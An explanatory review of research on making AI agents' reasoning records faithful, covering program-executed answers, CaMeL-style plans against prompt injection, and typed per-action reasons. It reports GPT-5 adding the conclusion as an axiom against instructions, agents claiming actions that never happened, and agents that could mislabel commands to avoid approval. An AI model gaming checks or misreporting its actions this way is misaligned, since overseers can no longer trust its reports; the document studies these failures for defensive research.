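# Can structured records make tool-using AI agents' reasoning faithful?

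## What makes a reasoning record faithful, and where the guarantee comes from

Large language models can write out their reasoning in free-form text, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question or take an action. This often improves the answer and looks like an explanation of it, but a model can write a sensible argument and reach its conclusion some other way. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what produced the behavior. Around 2023, several groups found a way to get faithfulness from the design of the system, at least for questions that can be stated formally. The model writes a program, ordinary software runs it, and the output is the answer. It is much less clear whether anything similar can work for AI agents, which use tools to carry out long, open-ended tasks.

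### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the situation, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model produces some reasoning about the task and then a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Here the tool is the command line, and the arguments are a command that prints the README and the folder to run it in. The model cannot run the command itself, so the software around it, called the harness, runs it, appends the file's contents to the conversation and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool call, in this case to report that it has added a diagram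 of the client/server architecture.

(Usage varies a little. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "scaffolding" for the prompt, the tool descriptions and the output format, while other developers use "scaffold" and "harness" for the same thing.)

To find out what an agent did, a reader has its reasoning, the tool call, the tool's output and the closing message. The call reliably shows what was run, because the harness executed exactly that command. The closing message is less reliable, because the agent can report something that didn't happen. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that says it has booked a flight, a claim that has to be checked by looking for the reservation in the airline's database. The reasoning is harder still to check, because it concerns why the agent made the call, and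 no database records that. In Codex, the user's machine receives only a readable summary of the reasoning and an encrypted remainder.

Here, "reasoning record" means any account an agent leaves of why it acted, whether free text, a filled-in field, a plan or a report.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Much of the later work takes its definition of faithfulness from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it reflects the model's true reasoning process. It can have either property without the other. In the paper's example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation gives the model's actual reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

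People cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanations is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided.

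Free-form reasoning shows the same split. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a model that gave the same answer to two logically opposed questions about a pair of locations. It gave a plausible argument each time and never mentioned the order of the locations. A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) divides such failures into reasoning that includes something that was not a real reason and reasoning that omits a real one.

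In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) define faithfulness in causal terms, which makes it testable. The record M is a mediator, meaning that it should carry the influence of the input X to the decision Y. The model is faithful to M if task-relevant changes in M produce the corresponding changes in Y. For example, when a model grades a chemistry exam, X is the student's answer, M is a checklist of true-or-false items with points attached, and Y is the total. If someone changes a two-point item from true to false but leaves the student's answer alone, the total should drop by two. Such an edit, with everything else fixed, is called an intervention.

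Agreement between M and Y is little evidence that Y was derived from M. A model that writes its decision after its record can use both X and M, so Y = f(X, M), and X can affect Y through the record or directly. The model may work out the total directly from the student's answer and write a checklist that happens to match. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited free-form chains of thought and found that models relied on them heavily in some tasks and hardly at all in others. Somov and colleagues later found that structured records are often no more faithful.

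### Answers computed from a program

One way to make a record faithful is to prevent the model from reaching an answer without using the record. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) starts from cases where a model's output plainly did not follow from its written reasoning. In one, a model worked through a grade-school math problem and answered "0", a number that appeared nowhere in its working. In another, the reasoning for a household robot mentioned only visiting the table and the counter, but the plan also had the robot pick things up and put them down.

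Their system, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, has two stages. In the first, translation, a language model turns the question into a chain that mixes plain-language comments with code. In the second, problem solving, a deterministic solver runs the code and returns the answer. Take their question about a parking lot: there are 3 cars, 2 more arrive, how many are there now? The model breaks it into smaller questions, notes which depend on which, and writes code for each, roughly like this:

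```
# 1. How many cars are there in the beginning? (independent)
cars_at_start = 3
# 2. How many cars arrive? (independent; "2 more cars arrive")
cars_arriving = 2
# 3. How many cars are in the parking lot? (depends on 1 and 2)
answer = cars_at_start + cars_arriving
```

A Python interpreter executes these lines and returns 5. The model could surely have produced "5" without them, but the system takes its answer from the interpreter, which receives only the code. If the second number were changed to 4, the answer would become 7, whatever the original question was. In the notation above, Y = S(M), where S is the solver. The input X is not an argument of S, so it can affect the answer only through M.

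This is a structural guarantee, meaning that faithfulness follows from how the system is built, because the software computes the behavior from the record. The team's summary on DebugML uses the phrase "faithful-by-construction". Jacovi and Goldberg expected strict faithfulness to be more or less unattainable, because an explanation only approximates the process it explains and so must fail on some inputs. Their argument doesn't apply to the parking-lot program, which is itself the computation that gave 5.

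*LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to logic puzzles. The model writes down the problem and leaves the method to a solver. For a puzzle about five books on a shelf, with the blue book to the right of the yellow one, the model writes that each book has a position from 1 to 5 and that the blue book's number is larger than the yellow book's. A constraint solver then searches for an arrangement. For other kinds of puzzle, the system uses a theorem prover or a logic programming engine. If the solver returns an error, the model receives the message and tries again.

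Jacovi and Goldberg also warned that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone checks it, and Logic-LM shows why the warning applies even here. When a formulation would not run, the system fell back on an ordinary chain of thought. On a set of law-school admission questions, only 32.6 percent of GPT-4's formulations ran before any repair, so without repair about two-thirds of the answers had no structural guarantee. A smaller gap appears after the solver runs, because its output sometimes has to be turned back into English ("the convertible is the oldest"), and for some problems a language model did this.

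Both systems are now mainly of historical interest, and their accuracy figures come from models that have long been surpassed. In 2023 the solver did work that the model could not. When Lyu and colleagues removed the interpreter and had the model state the answer itself, its score on grade-school math fell from 72.3 to 21.5 percent. Models no longer need that help with school arithmetic, but the structural argument never depended on their needing it.

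### The translation step

The guarantee covers only the steps from the program to the answer. It does not cover translation, where the model turns an informal task into a formal record, and Lyu and colleagues say explicitly that this step stays opaque. Pan and colleagues describe their reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct", but this conflates faithfulness with correctness. The answer follows from the formulation even when the formulation is wrong, in which case the system gives a faithful account of how it solved a different problem.

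That happens easily. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and wrote a constraint placing Dan over Eve. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, gives a simpler example, which states that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The solver returns "uncertain" because the translation left out that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. Error messages don't help with such mistakes because the formulation still runs. On one set of expert-written logic problems, Pan and colleagues' repair loop raised the share of GPT-4 formulations that ran from 79.9 to 85.8 percent, while accuracy among those that ran fell from 80.4 to 79.9 percent.

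Even within the record, the guarantee covers only the step from the code to the answer. The interpreter skips the comments, which are the part most people would read. Lyu and colleagues did not force comments and code to agree, and when they checked the math problems, between 1.0 and 8.9 percent of the chains broke at least one of their consistency rules, for instance by using a quantity in the code that the comment had not listed. The code can also contain facts that the model supplied from memory. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model first states the two densities, and the solver only compares them. These facts can be wrong. When asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the system correctly answered yes, and the answer followed from the record, but the record included the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. Nothing in the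 design prevents a model from writing only the line `answer = 5`, which would be faithful but would not show how the model reached the answer.

Better models have not closed the gap. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 English logic problems into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and then prove them. When a model did both in one pass, it generally reported failure rather than force a proof through, and the team found no systematic cheating, though they caution that their methods could miss some. They then separated the two steps and told the models not to change the finished translation during the proof. GPT-5 added new axioms at the proof stage in 107 runs, and in most of the cases they classified, the added axiom was the conclusion it had to prove. DeepSeek-R1 rarely did this, and its errors came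 in the translation instead.

One problem shows both patterns. The premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to prove is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 accurately translated the premise as a statement about a place, could not derive the statement about the event from it, and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion and the proof trivial. Comparing the two stages exposes the extra axiom, but the team's judge model missed the mistranslation. The models were told to keep the translation unchanged, but no software enforced this. Software that passed the original axioms directly to the proof checker would have blocked GPT-5's additions but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation.

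People who build tests for these systems have the same problem. *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese logic problems whose reference answers come from executed code, used two models to translate each problem independently, then added several layers of auditing and review by human experts. It still warns that a misreading shared by everyone involved could have gone undetected.

### From one question to many decisions

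The closest example to an agent in Lyu and colleagues' paper is a household robot. A user has spilled a coke and wants the robot to throw it away and bring something to clean up with. The model translates this request into a goal in a formal planning language, and a planner works out the steps, starting with finding the coke, picking it up, finding the trash and putting it there. This works because the robot has a short, fixed list of possible actions and a known set of objects and places, and because the plan does not depend on anything the robot discovers along the way.

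Codex, by contrast, cannot use the README's contents until it has read the file. Each decision has its own input, the user's request plus everything the tools have returned so far, and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of calls before it hands control back. Mistakes carry forward from one step to the next, as Anthropic points out, and many tasks have more than one correct solution. There is usually no single formal question to translate at the start. If the agent writes a reason and then a call, with the whole history in view, each call can draw on that history directly and bypass the recorded reason. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that includes an encrypted item, so later decisions draw partly on unreadable history.

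An agent does start with one small structural guarantee, since the harness executes each tool call as the model wrote it. That settles what the agent did and leaves open why. Proposals for agents differ mainly in how much of the "why" they try to bring under the same kind of control, and they center on four kinds of record:

- An executable plan is a plan in the form of code that an interpreter runs, so that the tool calls are the ones the plan makes.
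- A typed action is a tool call that must carry fields from a fixed schema, such as the kind of act and the reason for it.
- A tool-call log is the harness's own record of the calls it executed and their results, which a reader can hold against the agent's work report, the summary that the agent writes of what it did and found.
- A free-form chain of thought has no required structure and does not determine the action by design, so any confidence in it has to come from testing or training.

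## The case for plans that are executed as programs

The main argument for executable plans is that they extend the parking-lot program's guarantee to tool calls, because the agent can act only through the code it has written. The whole program also exists before the first call, so people or software can check it and, if necessary, stop it before it runs.

Most recent work on such plans comes from computer security, where researchers aim to stop the text an agent reads from redirecting its actions. This requires strictly separating the plan from the data, and the same separation makes the plan a faithful record.

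### From lists with blanks to programs

*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) separated planning from tool use mainly to save money. Most agents at the time followed ReAct, the usual agent loop with written reasoning before each tool call. Each round sends the whole history back to the model, so the total text it processes grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

In ReWOO, a Planner writes all the steps before any tool runs and leaves numbered blanks for the results. To find out whether this year's Speaker of the House is older than last year's, it might plan to look up one Speaker as #E1 and the other as #E2, then compare their ages. A Worker fills in the blanks by calling the tools. A Solver, also a language model, reads the plan and the results and writes the answer. On six public benchmarks with GPT-3.5, ReWOO used 64 percent fewer tokens (the word fragments that models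 process) than ReAct and was 4.4 percentage points more accurate.

This plan determined the tool calls but not the answer. The Solver did better when its prompt told it to use the evidence "with caution", perhaps because it could then make up for mistakes in the plan. That freedom would also let its answer depart from the plan. A list of blanks also can't include a conditional step such as "if the search finds nothing, try another source".

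Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, used a format that does have conditions and loops. Their agent, CodeAct, writes Python instead of single tool calls, so one action can run the same series of tools on every item in a list. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, the best of 17 models, a version of GPT-4, completed 74.4 percent with code and 53.7 percent with calls written as text. With code, it also took about two fewer turns per task. But each piece of code determines only its own calls, and after reading the output, the model can write any new code it likes.

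CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines the two ideas. The model writes a real program in full before seeing any data.

### One office task in CaMeL

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a small example of a CaMeL program. Suppose a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in the team's general channel. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes roughly this:

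```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
address = query_ai_assistant(f"Find Bob's address in: {messages}", EmailAddress)
send_direct_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The planning model never sees the channel. The interpreter runs the first line, stores the messages and tags them with where they came from and who may read them. The second line passes the messages to another language model, which has no tools and can only return a value of type `EmailAddress`. The interpreter stores that value with a tag derived from the messages' tag. Posts in the channel can therefore change, at most, the address in that variable here.

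Before the third line runs, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their tags to a policy, an ordinary Python function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The words "Meeting at 3pm" come from the program itself, while the address comes from the channel through the second model. A lenient policy would allow the message. A stricter one, listed by Nikolaou and colleagues, forbids direct messages to recipients taken from untrusted sources and would block this plan even though it is harmless.

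CaMeLoT, an addition to CaMeL, checks some policies before the program starts. It maps the paths the program could take and searches them all for violations. In a security team's workflow, for example, it can look for any path on which the agent disconnects a computer before confirming which computer it is. If it finds one, it sends that path back to the planning model, which repairs the program. The check treats loops as if they could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. Nobody can search a free-form chain of thought this way, because free text does not define a set of possible next steps.

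### What follows from the program, and what does not

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines a CaMeL plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given what the tools return. In symbols, A = I(P, D), where A is the sequence of calls, P the program, D the data from the tools and I the interpreter. As in the parking-lot case, the user's request and the planning model's unrecorded reasoning can affect the outcome only through the program, but here the interpreter also receives data. The data can fill in values and select among branches that the planner wrote, but it cannot add a call.

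So every call traces back to a line of the program, and every argument to the program's text or to earlier results. A reader can tell without running an experiment that Bob gets no message if the third line is deleted, and a different time if "3pm" is changed to "4pm". Errors are also easier to locate. *ActionEngine* (2026) describes a web agent that runs its program as separate nodes, so that a failure can be traced to one action or one computation.

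Tracing data is harder than tracing calls. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports gaps in CaMeL's tags. Suppose a program sets `urgent = True` and then changes it to `False` if the inbox contains no complaint. When there is a complaint, the second assignment never runs and `urgent` stays true. Its value now depends on the inbox, but its tag still shows only the program as its source, because CaMeL updates a variable's tag only on the branch it takes. Garby and colleagues built their own interpreter, with computer-checked proofs that its tracking does not leak in this way. The gap is therefore a fault in CaMeL's implementation rather than in the idea, but it shows that a record of where data came from is only as reliable as the interpreter that keeps it.

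The three-line program also doesn't show why the agent chose this plan, for example why the planning model looked in the general channel and not in an address book. Choosing the plan is the translation step again, and it is probably harder here than in a logic puzzle, because an errand rarely comes with a full statement of what counts as doing it right.

The program also doesn't show what happens inside the call to the second model. If the channel mentions two Bobs, that model picks one, and the record shows which address it returned but not why. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes more generally that even when a plan fixes the series of calls, the data can still change their inputs.

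A plan can be binding and still reveal little about what an agent will do. In one test by Garby and colleagues, an agent had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model could not see the file, so it wrote a small general-purpose interpreter, a loop with one instruction for each available tool. Every call still traced back to a line of the program, but those lines allowed almost any action, and the file determined which ones the agent took. Like the one-line program `answer = 5`, the loop was faithful but uninformative. The guarantee that an agent's calls follow its program is therefore more useful when the program is more specific.

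It also stops where a program calls another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran three agents, each with its own CaMeL. The first retrieved a summary of some data and put it in an instruction to another agent. That agent wrote its plan from the instruction, so the data could shape the plan. They propose sending instructions and data through separate channels and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

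### What it costs to plan before seeing the data

Most of these systems have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, Slack and travel. Other groups have rerun CaMeL on it and found large losses in task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks, against 59 for a system that keeps the step-by-step loop. *AgentSys* (2026) reports 30.0 percent for CaMeL and 63.5 percent for an agent with no defenses, and attributes the difference to rigid execution paths. That comparison used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now very old, and weak models do badly at writing a whole program before seeing any tool results.

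Garby and colleagues measured how much of the loss in task completion under CaMeL comes from its policy checks. On the 16 banking tasks, with three runs of each, GPT-5.2 completed 66.7 percent with the checks off and 37.5 percent with them on. A second model fell from 70.8 to 37.5 percent. The sample is small, with margins of error of more than 20 points either way, but the reason for the drop is fairly clear. Some tasks require the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The interpreter blocks these payments because the details come from an untrusted source and the payment tool requires trusted inputs. The team's own agent can declare in its program that it accepts a particular flow of this kind. Without that option, completion fell from 75.0 to 62.5 percent with one model and from 64.6 to 54.2 percent with another.

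These refusals come from enforcing security policies, which a faithful record doesn't need. Someone who only wants to know why a payment went out can keep the tags and leave the policies off. The drawback of executable plans themselves is that the agent must commit to a program early. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this more directly by running CaMeL without policies. Their main test was AssetOpsBench, where a lead agent delegates work on industrial equipment to four specialized agents. Over 112 tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models, and by 13.4 points across the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

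Most of the failures occurred because a tool's result showed that the task needed another step, which the program didn't include. An ordinary agent would have made the extra call. In other cases, a specialized agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The program then used the wrong data because it didn't check the dates. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's output before it receives any, so the team had to add those formats to the tool descriptions.

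Writing code does not seem to lower agents' performance much. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, had agents write type-checked programs in the language Scala, but let them read the results and write more, as CodeAct does. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models did between 0.8 and 3.7 points better with programs than with ordinary tool calls. On repairs to real software, the one model tested scored 41.7 percent with programs, down from 43.3. Most of the loss under CaMeL therefore presumably comes from having to write all the code in advance.

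### Replanning after each result

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) calls a static, one-shot plan "inherently brittle" and recommends that a model review the plan after every step, with the option to write a new one. Replanning weakens the structural guarantee, because a model that has read the results so far writes each new plan, and no program determines what that plan contains. The guarantee then covers only the steps between one plan and the next. If the agent replans after every call, the only guarantee left is that the harness executes each call as written, which is true of any agent.

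In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) describe the problem as a dilemma. If a designer tries to anticipate everything that might go wrong, the plan has to permit so much that it hardly constrains the agent. If the system instead regenerates the plan at each step from the results so far, it is a ReAct agent again.

A program can contain conditions and loops, so a good planner can write the adjustments in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested this where it looked least promising, with agents that operate a computer through its screen and normally look at it before every click. The planning model instead wrote one program without seeing the screen, with fallbacks for the states it expected, such as a cookie banner covering the page. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than 4 branches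 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that did not run, but the fallbacks still mattered. On 60 tasks, with three attempts at each, the completion rate rose from 18.3 to 58.3 percent when the prompt taught the planner to observe, verify and only then act.

That is good evidence that planners can anticipate more than one would expect. Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57 percent of the performance of frontier models, but they got that figure, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, by counting a task as done if any of five programs succeeded. With a single program, the figure is 28 percent. Stronger planners did better in their tests, and planners have improved a lot since then.

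In AgentDojo plans, nearly 80 percent of the branches depend on ordinary computation. In the computer-use plans, the program typically calls a model to judge whether, say, a cookie banner is visible, and branches on the yes-or-no answer. A reader can see the answer and the branch the agent took, but not why the model gave that answer. The more situations a plan covers, the more of its decisions may depend on such calls.

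Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, report the most encouraging result so far. Their web agent, Baya, writes a Python program and tests it against simulated responses before running it on the live site. Baya completed 77.8 percent of 581 tasks on WebArena Verified, a set of realistic website tasks, while a ReAct agent with the same documentation and programming interfaces completed 66.7 percent. Planning in advance therefore need not reduce the number of tasks completed, at least when the agent knows exactly which operations are available. The team had to build that knowledge by hand for every site because most sites don't provide it. One forum's own interface covered only a third of its tasks. Baya took 327 seconds per task, against 87 for the ReAct agent, and some of its advantage may come from the extra work of writing tests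 and retrying.

How widely plans can be executed as programs depends on the tasks. Assuming complete interfaces, *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) found no task in the original WebArena benchmark whose steps depended on instructions that the agent would discover only along the way. According to Chow and colleagues, 81 percent of the tasks needed no model while the program ran, and the other 19 percent needed one only to interpret text. But people write benchmark tasks to have a definite outcome. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot handle a task such as finding the email from the boss and doing whatever it says. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) found that its full-plan agent often left out essential steps or added unnecessary ones, and the paper recommends deciding step by step where the agent cannot predict the next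 page.

Some replanning therefore seems unavoidable, and several designs try to limit how much freedom it gives back to the model. Baya replans only when a program fails, at most three times, and the planning model sees only the old program and a restricted error message, such as a note that a filter doesn't exist. In Kaer, an agent that fails chooses the reason for the failure from a fixed list, and the planner must repair the plan using a fixed set of operations on the remaining steps. On two recent GPT-5.6 models, Kaer completed 64.3 and 65.7 percent of tasks that required replanning, against 54.3 and 34.3 percent for an earlier system that could replan only within its original policy. Garby and colleagues move the revisions to a practice run in an artificial environment, after which the agent uses a single finished program in the real environment. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026),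 a study of robots, includes a control condition in which the model inspects the scene first, then writes one branching program that runs without the model.

In all of these, the planner still makes an unexplained choice when it writes or repairs a plan. It makes fewer such choices, though, and in Baya and Kaer the information behind each revision is small enough to record in full. The objection is right about agents that replan freely at every step, but it is much weaker against an agent that runs a 200-line program and revises it once because of a known error.

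### Advisory plans

Many agents write a plan that no interpreter runs. The plan is text in the model's context, and the model can bypass it like any other free-form reasoning. *The Default Trap* (2026) studies advisory plans like these. The application inserts the plan as a message, and the experimenters test its effect by deleting it and seeing whether the agent's behavior changes. They need this experiment because the design doesn't guarantee that the plan has any effect. Finding out how often coding agents depart from their stated plans likewise requires field studies.

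Some systems enforce only part of a plan. In *RunAgent* (2026), an executor works through a plan in ordinary language, one step at a time. If a step has a prefix that names a method, the executor must use that method. For a step without one, a model judges whether a tool would help and, if so, writes the call. The executor must therefore follow the plan's order, but the model decides how to carry out each unmarked step when it gets there. Two agents can show a user the same numbered list even if only one of them is bound by it, and telling them apart requires checking how the harness uses the list.

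## The case for a typed reason attached to every action

An agent that must see each result before choosing its next step cannot commit to a whole program in advance, but a designer can still require it to give a reason for each action. The harness already controls which tool calls run, so it can make the reason a required argument and refuse any call without one. The agent can still choose its steps as it goes, and the model writes an explanation for every action before the action takes effect.

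### The Epistemic Agent

The Epistemic Agent, which Martin Monperrus described in September 2026 in the blog series *coding-agent*, is an example of attaching a typed reason to every action. Monperrus notes that a week-old transcript of a coding agent shows commands such as `ls` and `pytest -q`, but not what the agent thought it was doing. The model's free-form reasoning is a poor substitute for a recorded reason because it is long, doesn't line up with the tool calls and often never reaches the user.

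The agent's shell tool therefore has three mandatory arguments. The first is the command, the second is the type of act, and the third is the reason, in free text. There are seven types:

- `collect-info`: look at something without changing it.
- `change-state`: make a lasting change that is part of the task.
- `test-hypothesis`: run an experiment on a belief that might be wrong.
- `verify`: run a known check to confirm finished work.
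- `setup`: install or prepare something the task needs along the way.
- `revert`: undo an earlier change that proved wrong.
- `cleanup`: remove the agent's own temporary files.

The right type depends on the agent's situation, so the same command can have different types. Here are two invented calls that both run a project's tests:

```
command: pytest -q
type:    test-hypothesis
reason:  I believe the date parser drops the time zone. If the
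         time-zone test passes, that belief is wrong.
```

command: pytest -q
type:    verify
reason:  The parser fix is finished. Confirm that all tests pass.
```

A log of commands would show the same line in both cases, but a failed test supports the agent's suspicion in the first and means the finished work is broken in the second.

The harness rejects a call if the type is missing or not on the list, or if the reason is shorter than 20 characters. A `test-hypothesis` call must also state the belief and what would refute it. The model gets an error message and has to correct the call before the command can run. The tools for reading and editing files require a reason but no type, because the tool determines the kind of action.

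The harness adds each accepted call to a journal, with its type, reason and outcome, and rebuilds a readable report after every call. The report lists every `revert` in its own section, whereas agents' closing summaries tend to leave out dead ends. Monperrus has in mind regulated fields such as medical devices and avionics, where an auditor who wasn't there needs to know why the agent took each step.

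### What the harness can check

Declaring a type for each call lets the harness check the command against it. If a call declares `collect-info` but its command contains `rm`, `git commit` or `>` (which sends output to a file), the type and the command contradict each other, and the harness can reject the call without analyzing the task. It can also flag a `revert` that touches a file no earlier `change-state` call mentioned.

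Checks on the text of a command are easy to fool, even by accident. A harmless search for lines containing `>` could trigger one. `python process_orders.py` contains nothing suspicious, yet in one of the Epistemic Agent's demonstrations it writes the summary file that the task asks for. The agent correctly declared `change-state`, but if it had declared `collect-info`, a check for suspicious strings would have let the call through. Comparing the files before and after would reveal the change only once the command had run, so the harness would need to run it on a disposable copy to protect the originals.

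This matters most for permissions. Monperrus suggests rules such as "no `change-state` call without human approval", which are easy to write because the harness uses the type to tell whether a call changes anything. But the agent chooses the type. Such a rule is useful if the agent labels its calls honestly, but it offers little protection otherwise unless something else, such as read-only file access, enforces the same limit.

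No check on these fields can establish that the agent held the stated belief or ran the command because of it. Monperrus concedes this, calling a stated reason "a claim about an intention, not evidence of one", and compares it to a type annotation in a program, which is easy to write, can be checked against behavior and is occasionally false. Even a false reason beside a command is more useful to an auditor than the command alone, because later evidence can contradict the reason. Signing the journal would show that nobody had altered it, but not that the reasons were true.

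### Two demonstration runs

Monperrus reports two complete runs with a frontier model. In one, the agent fixed four logic bugs in a script that summarizes orders, using 8 calls. In the other, it removed unused functions from a software package in 15 calls, about two-thirds of which only collected information. Both runs passed the tasks' automatic checks.

An earlier failure by a weaker model on the script task is more informative. In the reason for one call, the agent wrote that there should be 4 unique customers and named them. The script's documentation asked for distinct customers across all orders, which made 7. Anyone reading the reasons could have spotted the misreading before the run ended, while the commands gave no hint of it. (Ordinary free-form reasoning might have revealed it too.)

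Two successful runs are weak evidence, since an agent that succeeded only half the time would pass both a quarter of the time. There was no comparison run without the extra fields, so we can't tell whether they helped or hindered the agent. Monperrus also reports no test of whether any of the 23 stated reasons was true.

Neither run includes a `test-hypothesis` call, which raises a further doubt. Monperrus takes the absence as a sign of honesty, since the model avoided the label rather than invent a hypothesis. That may be right, but fixing four bugs usually involves some guesses about their causes, and `test-hypothesis` is the only type with an additional requirement. The model may have chosen other labels because it was easier to meet the harness's requirements for them.

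### Schemas in deployed systems

Developers were already making models fill in reasoning fields before a decision, a practice known as schema-guided reasoning. *Schema-Guided Reasoning on vLLM* (2025), a tutorial, credits Rinat Abdullin with writing it up in 2024. The developer defines a form that puts the analysis fields before the decision fields. As the model writes, the software that runs it blocks any token that would break the form, so the fields always appear in the required order and contain the right type of content.

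The tutorial's example is an assistant that offers discounts to customers who might leave. It has to analyze the customer and calculate the profit before it fills in `max_discount_percent`. For a $200 cart with a 20 percent margin, it calculates a profit of $40 and sets the maximum discount at 15 percent. The form requires only that `max_discount_percent` be a number, so 95 would have been just as valid. The rule against exceeding the margin appears only in the field's description, which the model can disregard, though a line of ordinary code could enforce it. The tutorial nonetheless presents the log as the model's actual work.

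Abdullin's own demonstration agent, whose code MisreadableMind reposted in *Schema-Guided Reasoning (SGR) Demo with OpenAI*, has a similar gap. At each step, the model describes the current state, lists the remaining steps, says whether the task is complete and fills in a tool call. The program displays the first remaining step as the "Next Action" and copies it into a report. But it executes only the tool call and never checks whether the two agree. If the model listed "email the customer" and filled in a call to issue an invoice, the program would issue the invoice and report the email as the action.

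The best-documented deployed example is Parlant, a framework for customer-service agents. *Attentive Reasoning Queries* (Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz, 2025) describes its forms, which ask the model specific questions. Before a tool call, the model repeats the customer's last message, briefly explains whether the tool applies, gives the tool a score from 1 to 10, and then sets a field called `should_run` to true or false. The forms are partly meant to make the model restate important instructions just before it needs them, because models tend to recall recent text better.

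On 87 test scenarios with GPT-4o, agents using these questions succeeded 90.2 percent of the time, compared with 86.1 percent with free-form reasoning and 81.5 percent without reasoning. The gap between the two kinds of reasoning is hard to interpret because the worked examples in the structured prompts included answered questions, while those in the free-form prompts included only the final responses. Karov and colleagues also caution that the test set was modest and that they used only one family of models.

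Other systems use a single free-text field. *SEAR* (2026), which evaluates and routes requests to language models, puts a temporary reasoning field first in its form to avoid a separate model call. *Think-Augmented Function Calling* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) added a `think` argument to every tool, which raised the average share of tasks completed by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points across seven models.

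If these gains are real, then filling in the fields affects what models do, at least on average. The fields might help by letting the model do more computation before it acts, or by repeating an instruction it would otherwise have missed. Neither would mean that a particular decision came from the reason written beside it. Somov and colleagues note that developers adopt such forms because they expect to steer the outcome by editing the intermediate fields. That is a much stronger expectation, and it needs its own experiments.

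### Auditing the reason before the agent acts

A valid form can still contain a poor reason. SAVeR, a system that Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verify Before You Commit*, checks the content against the available evidence before the agent commits to an answer. One of their examples asks for the seated capacity of an arena, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model produces four candidate answers with step-by-step reasoning, each under instructions that encourage a different style, such as starting from assumptions or starting from evidence. One candidate estimates 3,500 to 4,000 seats from similar arenas and settles on 3,700.
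2. The system selects two candidates of good quality whose reasoning differs in structure, so that the audit doesn't examine the same mistake twice.
3. An auditor, which relies on the same underlying model, checks every step. It looks for missing assumptions, invalid preconditions, unjustified inferences, circular reasoning, contradictions and overgeneralizations. It flags the 3,700 as an unjustified inference.
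4. The model repairs only the flagged steps, and each repair has to meet a stated condition, such as citing a sentence that gives the capacity. The audit and repair repeat for up to ten rounds.
5. The system chooses between the repaired candidates by quality, with a penalty for any remaining violations. It then gives the answer and stores the reasoning in the agent's memory.

The selection in the second step is random but weighted. If *q* is a candidate's quality score, κ the similarity between two candidates (with 1 meaning identical) and β a constant, the probability of choosing candidates *i* and *j* is proportional to

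exp(2β(*q*ᵢ + *q*ⱼ)) · (1 − κᵢⱼ²).

Two candidates with the same structure have κ = 1, so the system never selects them together, however good they are.

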